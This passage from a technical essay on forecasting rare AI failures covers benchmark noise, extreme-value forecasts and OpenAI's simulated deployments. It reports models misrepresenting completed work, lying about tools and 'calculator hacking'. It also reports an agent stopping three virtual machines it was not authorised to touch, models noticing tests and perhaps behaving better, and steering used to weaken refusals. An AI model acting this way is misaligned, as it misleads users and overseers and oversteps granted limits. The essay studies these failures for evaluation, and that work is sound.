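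The rule would exclude the 15 easiest tasks in that table, which had pass rates between 92% and 98%. Agents still failed them 105 times in 1,845 runs. They include repairing a git repository, configuring a web server's log and merging data from several sources, which probably resemble routine work more closely than compiling the game *Doom* for an unusual processor, a task that no agent solved. On a task with a 50% pass rate, by contrast, a new fault that broke one run in a hundred would go unnoticed among the ordinary failures.

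Terminal-Bench's maintainers also remove tasks that have become too easy. For version 4.0, they dropped two tasks that each of the latest models had solved in all five runs. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a model that succeeds in five out of five runs could still have a failure rate as high as 45%. The other models' successes make so high a rate unlikely, but they don't show that any particular model solves the task reliably.

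### Memory limits and scores

Anthropic's study of infrastructure noise began after its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing environment. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processor time. The benchmark recommends amounts of each, and Anthropic's system treated them as strict limits, so a momentary rise in memory use could kill the container. The official leaderboard's provider let containers exceed the limits briefly.

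Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict limits to none, keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. The share of runs with infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict limits to 2.1% at three times the specified resources, and to 0.5% without limits. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points between the strict limits and no limits, more than chance would readily explain.

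The fall in errors does not account for most of that rise. Up to three times the specified resources, errors became much rarer but success rates changed no more than they might have by chance, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4. The extra memory let agents use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages or running heavy test suites.

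In the task bn-fit-modify, an agent must fit a statistical model. Some agents first install a standard collection of data-science packages, which under a strict limit exhausts the memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory. The ranking of two such agents could therefore depend on the machine's memory limit, because a strict limit favours methods that need little memory and a generous one favours agents that make good use of large tools.

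The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each with different amounts of memory. Success was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Anthropic suggests being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the entries used matching, documented configurations. A memory limit is a trigger, like the rate limit in the migration example, so a team that tests an agent on machines with plenty of memory before a large job will get no warning of failures on machines with less.

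### Changes from version 2.0 to 4.0

The maintainers have since revised the benchmark three times. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that the corrections in version 2.1 included eight tasks whose resource limits were too tight for at least one valid solution and nine that had broken because outside software had changed. They also included a task whose instructions asked for one database language while its tests expected another. Version 3.0 replaced the tasks with harder ones because leading agents' scores had bunched together. Harder tasks can make a small set better at separating strong agents. Terminal-Bench reports that the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 widened from 4.9 points on version 2.1 to 12.7 on version 3.0.

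| Version | Released | Tasks | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | – | – | – |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 83.8% | 78.9% | – |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | 33.8% | 21.1% | 34.4% |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 44.5% | 23.6% | 37.3% |

For version 4.0, the maintainers removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and adopted Anthropic's calibration method, running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that did not affect the results. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had been almost level on version 3.0, but Fable 5 led by 7.2 points on version 4.0. The new limits, the altered tasks and ordinary variation could all have contributed. Under the new numbering scheme, scores from different major versions are not comparable, so developers must rerun their agents when the first digit changes.

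Version 4.0 also gives every task an eight-hour limit, and Terminal-Bench reports that leading models now rarely or never reach it. In simonw's data for version 2.0, about 15% of runs ended in a timeout. The longer limit makes the score a cleaner measure of what agents can do, but the benchmark now seldom triggers the code that handles timeouts.

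## Forecasting failures in 90,000 queries from 900

After 900 runs without a particular failure, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 300 by the rule of three, or 300 failures in 90,000 runs. Counting clean runs can't give a tighter limit, because it doesn't distinguish runs that almost failed from runs that were never at risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead estimates how likely a model was to fail on each test query (a single request that gets a single reply), whether or not it failed. It then uses the test queries with the highest estimates to forecast the highest failure probability for any query in a set up to 900 times larger.

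### A failure probability for each query

The same query can get a safe reply a thousand times and a harmful one the next time. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the failure its elicitation probability. We can estimate it by sending the query many times and counting the failures. If the failure is a specific piece of text, we can instead multiply the model's probabilities for the tokens in that text. This calculation is quick even when the chance is one in a million, which would take millions of replies to measure by sampling.

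Small failure probabilities are common. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once at temperature 0, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

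Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest probability among *n* queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when users send each query once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

The overall risk of a failure can be high even when each query is very unlikely to fail. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of failure, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails.

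### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

The forecast starts by converting each probability *p* into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log *p*)

The conversion maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. A probability of 0.0001 becomes −2.220, 0.001 becomes −1.933 and 0.5 becomes 0.367.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that under fairly general conditions the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the Gumbel type. In its upper tail, each equal step up in score divides the share of queries above that score by the same factor. If *Q* is the score that one query in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*

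log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*

where *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Solving for *Q* gives

*Q* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

(The paper prints this solution with the opposite sign on *b*, which doesn't follow from the equation before it.) Reversing the conversion turns the score *Q* back into a probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*)).

To find *a* and *b*, the researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. With 1,000 queries, the highest score corresponds to a share of 1/1,000 and the tenth highest to 10/1,000.

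Suppose a team wants to forecast how readily its coding agent will run the git command that discards all uncommitted changes, which did damage in the Bun migration. It collects 1,000 moments from past runs at which the agent was about to choose its next command, and computes the probability of that command at each one. The agent never chose it in the trial. The highest of the 1,000 probabilities is 0.001, the tenth highest is 0.0001, and the scores in between happen to lie on the line through those two. Then

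*a* = (log 0.001 − log 0.01) / (−1.933 + 2.220) ≈ −8.0

and *b* ≈ −22.4. For 100,000 decisions, *Q* is about −1.36, and the forecast probability is about 2%.

| Number of decisions | Probability that one decision in this many exceeds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

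Written as powers of ten, the probabilities are 10 to the power −4, −3, −2.25, −1.69 and −1.27, so the exponent moves a quarter of the way to zero each time the number of decisions grows tenfold. On the same line, the behaviour frequency, meaning the share of decisions with a probability of 10% or more, would be about one in 6.6 million.

The team had less than a 10% chance of seeing the command even once in its 1,000 decisions, so a clean trial was likely. The probabilities indicate a risk that the failure count doesn't show, but the forecast depends on very few measurements. If the highest probability had been 0.002 instead of 0.001, with the other scores again on the line, the forecast for 100,000 decisions would have been 5.9%, nearly three times as high.

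### Accuracy on models from 2024

Jones and colleagues mainly tested misuse, through requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances, and the researchers computed the probability that the model under test would reply to each query with one particular harmful sentence. They tested four models, all from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained as assistants. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

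They compared these forecasts with those from a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the evaluation set and estimates the extremes from that curve. Its forecast of the worst query therefore depends mostly on ordinary queries.

Across all settings, 72% of the extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual worst-query risk. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The extreme-value method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate in half of cases, so the extreme-value forecasts were somewhat too pessimistic.

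The average errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Evaluation queries | Queries in the forecast | Extreme-value error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.15 | 2.10 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 2.20 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 90,000 | 1.33 | 2.77 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.29 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 1.37 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 90,000 | 1.21 | 2.51 |

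With only 100 evaluation queries, the extreme-value method was slightly worse than the baseline at 10,000 queries and only slightly better at 50,000. In a set that small, the ten highest scores are the top tenth, which is not a very extreme tail. The low error for 90,000 queries may be partly luck, since 100,000 queries allow only one test of a forecast from 1,000 to 90,000, compared with nine separate tests of a forecast from 1,000 to 10,000.

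Averaged over all settings, the extreme-value forecasts were off by 1.7 powers of ten and the log-normal forecasts by 2.4. The extreme-value method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so its other forecasts must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. The absolute errors were small, averaging below 0.02, because the probabilities themselves were tiny. Still, a team that makes a single forecast can't tell whether it is one of the accurate ones, and the method doesn't yet provide a margin of error.

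The extreme-value method had a larger advantage in forecasting behaviour frequency, with an average error of 0.8 against 3.7 for the baseline. The baseline's error in these forecasts rose with more data, from 3.3 with 100 evaluation queries to 4.0 with 1,000. When forecasting aggregate risk from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000, the extreme-value method had an error of 1.3 and the baseline 2.5.

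In an experiment closer to ordinary use, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about whether to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, under 100,000 sets of standing instructions for jobs such as sales or medical assistance. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. A developer would most need a forecast when no instructions in the evaluation set had made the bad answer the more likely one. In those cases the advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline.

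Most of these tests used the probability of a fixed text, but a real failure can usually take many forms. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries, or 500 when failures were very rare, and counted a reply as a failure if it contained a telltale keyword. The average forecast error was 0.17, and in three quarters of cases the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst probability would exceed 50%. The method can therefore work without a fixed text, but this test required at least a million replies per substance.

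### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of replies needed. Evaluators alter the model so that it fails more often, collect replies from the altered version, and correct for the alteration afterwards. If the original model writes reply *x* with probability *p*(*x*) and the altered one writes it with probability *q*(*x*), the estimate from *k* replies is

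failure probability ≈ (1/*k*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the replies that fail

Suppose the original model writes a faulty line of code once in 10,000 replies and the altered model writes it in half of its replies. Each faulty reply from the altered model then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. A hundred replies from the altered model will contain about 50 faulty ones, and 50 × 0.0002/100 gives the original model's correct failure rate of 0.0001. A hundred replies from the original model would almost certainly contain no failures.

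Angell and colleagues create the altered model by steering, or changing the model's internal activations as it runs, to weaken its tendency to refuse. On the 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 replies generally agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary replies. Across their tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

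The method works only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. Suppose the original model makes error A twice in 100,000 replies and error B eight times, while the altered model makes error A half the time but error B only once in 100,000 replies. A sample of 1,000 replies from the altered model has a 99% chance of containing no B, and the estimate is then a fifth of the true rate. In the remaining 1% of samples, a single B has a weight of 8 and makes the estimate about 80 times too high, which brings the average across all samples up to the true rate.

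Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, observed this problem in generated code. Their method is for models that developers have fine-tuned to make a failure rarer. It reverses the effect of the fine-tuning on the token probabilities and continues in the same direction until the failure is common. It then measures the failure rate and how steeply the rate changes at that point, and extrapolates from these to estimate the rate in the actual model.

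In one task, Qwen3-8B has to write code that compares two secret values and always takes the same time. It fails if it uses an ordinary equality check, whose running time can leak information about the secret. With 1,024 graded replies per measurement, 37 of the method's 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates from direct counting, some of which were below one in 10,000. Reweighting also did well on short expressions like this one, where the failure has a single form. On whole functions, which can be insecure in several ways, its estimates were sometimes far off. In one case its estimate was about 1% of the true rate, while the trend's was 1.3 times the true rate. Some of the trend's estimates were also far off, including one that was five times too high and another that was eight times too low.

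Long replies are a further difficulty. A reply's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the two models multiply. If the altered model gives each token of a reply a probability 1% lower than the original does, the weight is about 1.6 after 50 tokens but more than 20,000 after 1,000. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, limit this effect by retraining the altered model with a penalty for straying from the original. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, and for some of the rarest events their method needed less than 1/800 of the computing time of direct sampling. But the models were small, most of the events were the appearance of a particular token, and the outputs were only 10 to 50 tokens long, whereas a coding agent can write thousands of tokens in a single run.

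Weighted ensemble sampling uses the original model unaltered. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause a batch of half-written replies at intervals, copy those that seem to be heading towards the failure and drop some of the others. The copies share the original's weight, so the total weight doesn't change and the final estimate is unbiased. In one test, the best settings were only about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and poor settings were less efficient.

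This approach lets evaluators change the definition of the failure later and reuse the same replies. When Liu and colleagues broadened a definition to cover more than six times as much probability, their new estimates were within 14% of the correct value, while two methods based on altered models were about 60% too low.

### From single replies to coding-agent runs

None of these experiments involved a coding agent working through a long task, where the cost of each run is an immediate obstacle. If a team estimated failure probabilities by running each of 900 tasks 100 times, it would need 90,000 runs, as many as the job it wanted to forecast. At about $3 per run, close to the median cost Ndzomga found on SWE-bench Verified, the trial would cost about $270,000. Even then, a task with a 0.1% failure probability would usually show no failures in its 100 runs. Jones and colleagues suggest saving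 money by stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the ten most dangerous, but a team has to see some failures before it can identify those queries.

Measuring token probabilities at single decisions, as in the git example, takes far less compute, but it requires access to those probabilities. Steering also requires the model's weights, which the developers of leading commercial models don't release. And because `git reset --hard`, `git restore .` and `git checkout .` can all discard uncommitted work, measuring the probability of only one command misses the others.

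A forecast for single decisions also differs from a forecast for whole runs. Runs in the ten-run experiment on SWE-bench Verified averaged 31 tool calls. At that rate, a migration of 10,000 files, with one run per file, would involve about 310,000 decisions. Decisions in the same run share a history, so 1,000 decisions from 30 runs are less informative than 1,000 from separate runs. The team would also have to sample decisions from throughout the runs, including late ones when the agent is recovering from errors, because the command may be much more likely then.

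All of these methods require evaluators to define the failure by the time they grade the replies. A team can measure the chance of a destructive command only if someone has thought of that command. Li and colleagues' method partly fills this gap by bounding the chance of meeting a new kind of failure, but it doesn't predict what that failure will be.

The evaluation queries must also come from the same distribution as later use, and a rough resemblance may not be enough. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make the request more effective. The rewordings often changed the failure probability by several powers of ten. With 100 replies per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the original requests but to 61% of the most dangerous rewordings. If coding agents are similarly sensitive, a trial with carefully written task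 descriptions could poorly predict failures on the hurried ones users write.

Angell and colleagues successfully forecast the worst-case risk of queries outside their evaluation set. However, they divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions both inside and outside that set. The result is therefore stronger evidence about new wordings of known requests than about new kinds of work.

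Some estimates deliberately use an artificial distribution of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measure how often models write far too much or repeat themselves. They repeatedly select the prompts that gave the most extreme replies and search for similar ones, tracking how improbable each step is. The method needs only prompts and replies, so they could also test commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts are random strings of tokens chosen with the help of another model, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Developers can get closer to real use by drawing test queries from past usage, as OpenAI does when it replays real traffic.

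Even a perfect sample of past tasks can miss triggers that appear only at scale. The forecast allows for worse queries turning up as the number of queries grows, but it assumes each query's failure probability stays the same however many agents are running at once. In the rate-limit example, that probability is zero when one agent works alone. The logarithm of zero isn't finite, so there are no finite scores to fit a trend to. The fault is also in the harness, so the model's token probabilities don't reflect it.

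Before the Bun migration, a team could have measured how likely its agent was to run the git commands that did the damage, but those probabilities would not have shown that the commands become destructive when several agents share a folder.

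## OpenAI's simulated deployments of GPT-5 models

Before releasing a new model, OpenAI tests it by having it write the next reply in past conversations between users and its models, then counting how often that reply is bad. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares these counts with the rates OpenAI measured after release. Unlike the extreme-value forecasts for 90,000 queries, the method doesn't extrapolate, so it can only measure failures common enough to appear in the sample.

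### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and have a language model grade the replies. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
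5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the two rates.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation. Simulating several turns made no meaningful difference in preliminary experiments.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful replies, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as the model claiming to have finished work it hasn't done. The researchers left out business customers, conversations with attached files and all traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the main results are about chat.

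The team made only its GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome; it worked out those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. It registered a first set for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The published analysis uses the second set, which came after the release.

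### Forecasts compared with simpler methods

For nine of the harmful-reply categories, the researchers could compare the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In only 13 cases did the real rate change by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the test set in 7 (54%). Three of the test set's six misses concern extremist content, where no model gave an unsafe reply to the test prompts, so the test set predicted no change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the test set seven. When rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the test set in 9, which is little better than guessing.

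The forecast rates were often close to the real ones. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

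That correlation is weaker evidence for the simulation than it seems, because misbehaviour that is common in one model tends to be common in the next. Based on the published rates, the correlation with GPT-5.4's real rates is 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's real rates.

Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this simple method of assuming that nothing changes, and it did not. They scored each forecast *p* against the *K* bad replies found among *N* real ones:

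score = −(*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)) / *N*

A lower score is better because it means the forecast made the observed count less surprising. The simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66 in a test for an advantage). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Developers don't know before a release which categories will change that much, so they can't choose the better method for each.

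| Misbehaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

A single category can decide the average. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but it lost more on fabricated facts than it gained from that prediction. Without the fabricated-facts category, it would have come out ahead. A typo in the registered figures gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268. With the wrong number, the simulation appeared to be ahead, though not by a statistically significant margin.

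The simulation's rate forecasts were more accurate than those based on the Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047). The researchers don't count this as confirmation because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. The simulation had no significant advantage over either comparison method in the forecasts made before the release.

### The error on calculator hacking

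In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Reusing GPT-5.2's rate as the prediction would have been closer, at about a third of the real rate.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. This splits the error in two:

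forecast / real rate = (*A* / *B*) × (*B* / real rate)

*A* is the forecast, which is GPT-5.4's simulated rate on conversations from GPT-5.2. *B* is GPT-5.4's simulated rate on its own conversations. The first ratio reflects changes in what users ask. The second would be 1 if the simulation reproduced the real environment perfectly, because both of its rates use the same model and conversations.

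Changes in the conversations alone would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the simulated environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software that generated the test replies, which differed from the software that serves users. They have since fixed this. A larger sample would not have reduced the error, but the diagnosis is encouraging for OpenAI because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask.

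Later results suggest that the repairs worked, at least in part. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report OpenAI published with the model, describes simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar behaviour, where several errors were too large to be chance. However, because the simulation had changed, OpenAI could no longer fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with that model's real rates, so those forecasts remain unchecked.

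User behaviour also changes over time. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation, but it is still a reason to replay the most recent conversations available. Older public data are still somewhat useful to outsiders. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data.

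### New and rare kinds of misbehaviour

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that the researchers know of in this traffic. Their automated search found the behaviour in a simulation of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have discovered it before the release. This is a single success with an unusually frequent behaviour, so it is weak evidence about whether the search would find subtler ones.

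For GPT-5.4, the search covered about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kinds of behaviour. By the rule of three, the highest plausible rate for a single unseen behaviour would be 0.4 per 100,000 conversations. The researchers claim only that no new kind occurred in more than 2.9 per 100,000. Their limit is higher because they rely on the search to find a behaviour only if it appears at least ten times, and because they allow for up to ten new kinds at once. A behaviour with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 would appear 20 times in the sample on average, and fewer than ten times with a probability of only 0.5%. With ten such behaviours, the chance that at least one appears fewer than ten times is at most about 5%. The claim also assumes that the search never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times.

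OpenAI says that in these experiments the method could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

A chat can resume from its text alone, but a coding agent's next step also depends on files, running services and the effects of earlier commands. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model write the tools' responses. They took about 120,000 Codex runs that OpenAI employees had made with GPT-5.4 and had GPT-5.5 redo the final turn of each, which could include many tool calls.

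The tool simulator, itself based on GPT-5.4, had four sources to work from:

- the record of the original run, so that a repeated command could get the same response as before, including a temporary failure;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulator could execute commands that needed no outside systems;
- a database of tool calls and responses from other runs;
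- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another GPT-5.4-based judge the start of a run and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. With all four sources, the judge chose the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing and up from 11.6% without the sources. When GPT-5.4 redid its own runs, its misbehaviour rates were also roughly within the margin of error of the real ones.

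These are good results for ordinary tool use but weaker evidence about rare tool responses, because comparing one pair of endings at a time doesn't show whether full disks or lost connections occur as often as they should. Even if a simulator never produced a full disk, the judge could still be wrong nearly half the time. The sample also included only runs for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code.

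OpenAI has used the method on each major model since. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a forecast of slightly more misbehaviour than with GPT-5.4, nearly all of it minor. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more actions at severity 3, on a scale from 0 to 4, than for GPT-5.5. Severity 3 means that a reasonable user would not expect the action and would strongly object to it. When OpenAI monitored its employees' real use of Sol, it saw increases of similar size. In one real case, a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, chose three others without asking, and stopped their active processes.

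That match is the best evidence so far that simulated tools can help forecast a coding agent's behaviour. However, some of the replayed runs came from employees already using an almost finished version of Sol, so the result isn't purely a forecast.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the latest and clearest figures. Astra and Sol each redid the final turn of the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's at severity 3, a difference too large to be chance. In a batch of 1,000 tasks, the expected numbers would have been 0.6 and 1.3, too few to tell the models apart.

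The simulation was easier to recognise this time. A judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol mistook Astra's simulated endings for the real ones 42.6% of the time. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, the forecast is too low. OpenAI checked this by excluding every task on which either model had mentioned suspecting a test, and Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags. This check misses suspicions that the models didn't write down.

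This problem is much worse in benchmarks. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations and agent runs as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of runs from each group of conventional evaluations, including SWE-bench, as tests, often because of obvious signs such as a request for a file called `solution.py`. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real chats and 5.1% of simulated ones.

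### Triggers that a tool simulator leaves out

With simulated tools, the chance *q* that a trigger occurs depends on the simulator. The simulator can repeat a timeout from the record if the new model follows the same path as the old one. But if the new model calls a different service, the simulator has to invent a response and may leave out an error that the real service would have returned. Missing errors matter for the forecasts because, as Williams and colleagues note, unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. According to a reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tool errors and unexpected changes to files can also lead models to mention being tested, in real use as well as in simulation.

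The replay setup excludes some triggers of failure. Each replay has its own reconstructed copy of the code, so agents can't discard one another's work as they did in Bun's shared folder. A hundred replays don't put the load of a hundred agents on a live service, so they wouldn't reach the rate limit in the migration example. Evaluators can instruct a simulator to return such errors, as in tests with injected tool failures, but they have to think of the errors first.

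### Batches of 100 simulated customers at Nubank

A much smaller simulation can find faults that affect nearly every run. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a bank with many customers in Brazil, tests the customer-service agents that answer questions about its cards. Like coding agents, they work through tools. A simulator called Snowglobe writes messages from invented customers, intercepts the agent's tool calls and returns invented results in the correct format. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes on average.

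The simulations revealed failed tool calls and a server configured without a tool-call parser, the component that turns a model's text into a call the software can execute. Alcobaça and colleagues don't say how many conversations it took to find the missing parser, but a few would probably be enough, because such a fault should break almost every conversation that needs a tool.

Nubank also used the simulations to choose between versions of its agents. It compared 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and picked one based on the open-weight model Qwen3.5. In a later test with real customers, the share who finished without asking for a human rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. The live tests in the paper cover only versions that Nubank had selected, so they don't show whether the simulations also led it to reject good ones. Simulated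 and real scores for four earlier versions had a correlation of 0.74, but with only four points, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

The agent's searches of a knowledge base may use the real system, but Snowglobe simulates the response to any call that would read or change a customer's records. Alcobaça and colleagues note that this does not test the behaviour of the bank's own systems, delays, stored data that persists between conversations, or side effects. For example, if the real system took a minute to record an order for a replacement card, an agent that checked too early could conclude that the order had failed and place a second one. The same agent would pass in simulation, because Snowglobe keeps its answers consistent within a conversation and would show the order at once.

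The invented customers also differed from real ones. They wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, while real customers wrote 19. The simulator stopped after eight customer messages, so none of the 1,000 simulated conversations in the comparison had more than that, but about one in twenty real conversations had ten or more. A fault that begins at the ninth message therefore could not appear in the simulation.

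## Incorrect patches that pass SWE-bench's tests

The tests that grade patches on SWE-bench Verified miss some errors. Three studies estimate that roughly 9%, 11% and 20% of accepted patches are wrong. Running the agents again does not correct this, because the same tests grade every run.

### Tests from the developers' own fix

Each task comes from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the developers of an open-source Python project have already resolved. The agent sees the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the developers' fix (the reference patch) or the tests that came with it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that one set of these tests checks that a patch fixes the issue, and a second set checks that it has broken nothing else.

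The developers wrote these tests to check one particular solution. A few tests may be enough for a reviewer who can also read the code. But an agent may solve the problem differently and break something that the developers' solution didn't risk breaking.

SWE-bench's grader runs only the test files that the developers changed in their fix, so it can miss failures in the project's other tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's test files on 877 accepted patches from three agents. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed a test that the reference patch passed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 percentage points. In one Django task, an agent rewrote the function that encodes session data in an old format, and the matching decoder could no longer read the result. Django already had a test that exposed the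 problem, but the grader did not run it.

### A Django fix that changes one function of two

Running more of the existing tests helps only if one of them reaches the fault. The task django-11276 concerns `escape()`, which replaces characters that have special meaning in web pages with codes. The task is to change the format of some codes, so that an apostrophe becomes `&#x27;` instead of `&#39;`. Another function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses in a text into links. Because the text may already contain codes, `urlize()` first converts them back into ordinary characters.

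The reference patch updates both functions. A patch from the agent Trae updates only `escape()`, so `urlize()` still expects the old codes. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, give a simplified account of how this patch passes:

1. The developers' test gives `escape()` a string and compares the output with the new format.
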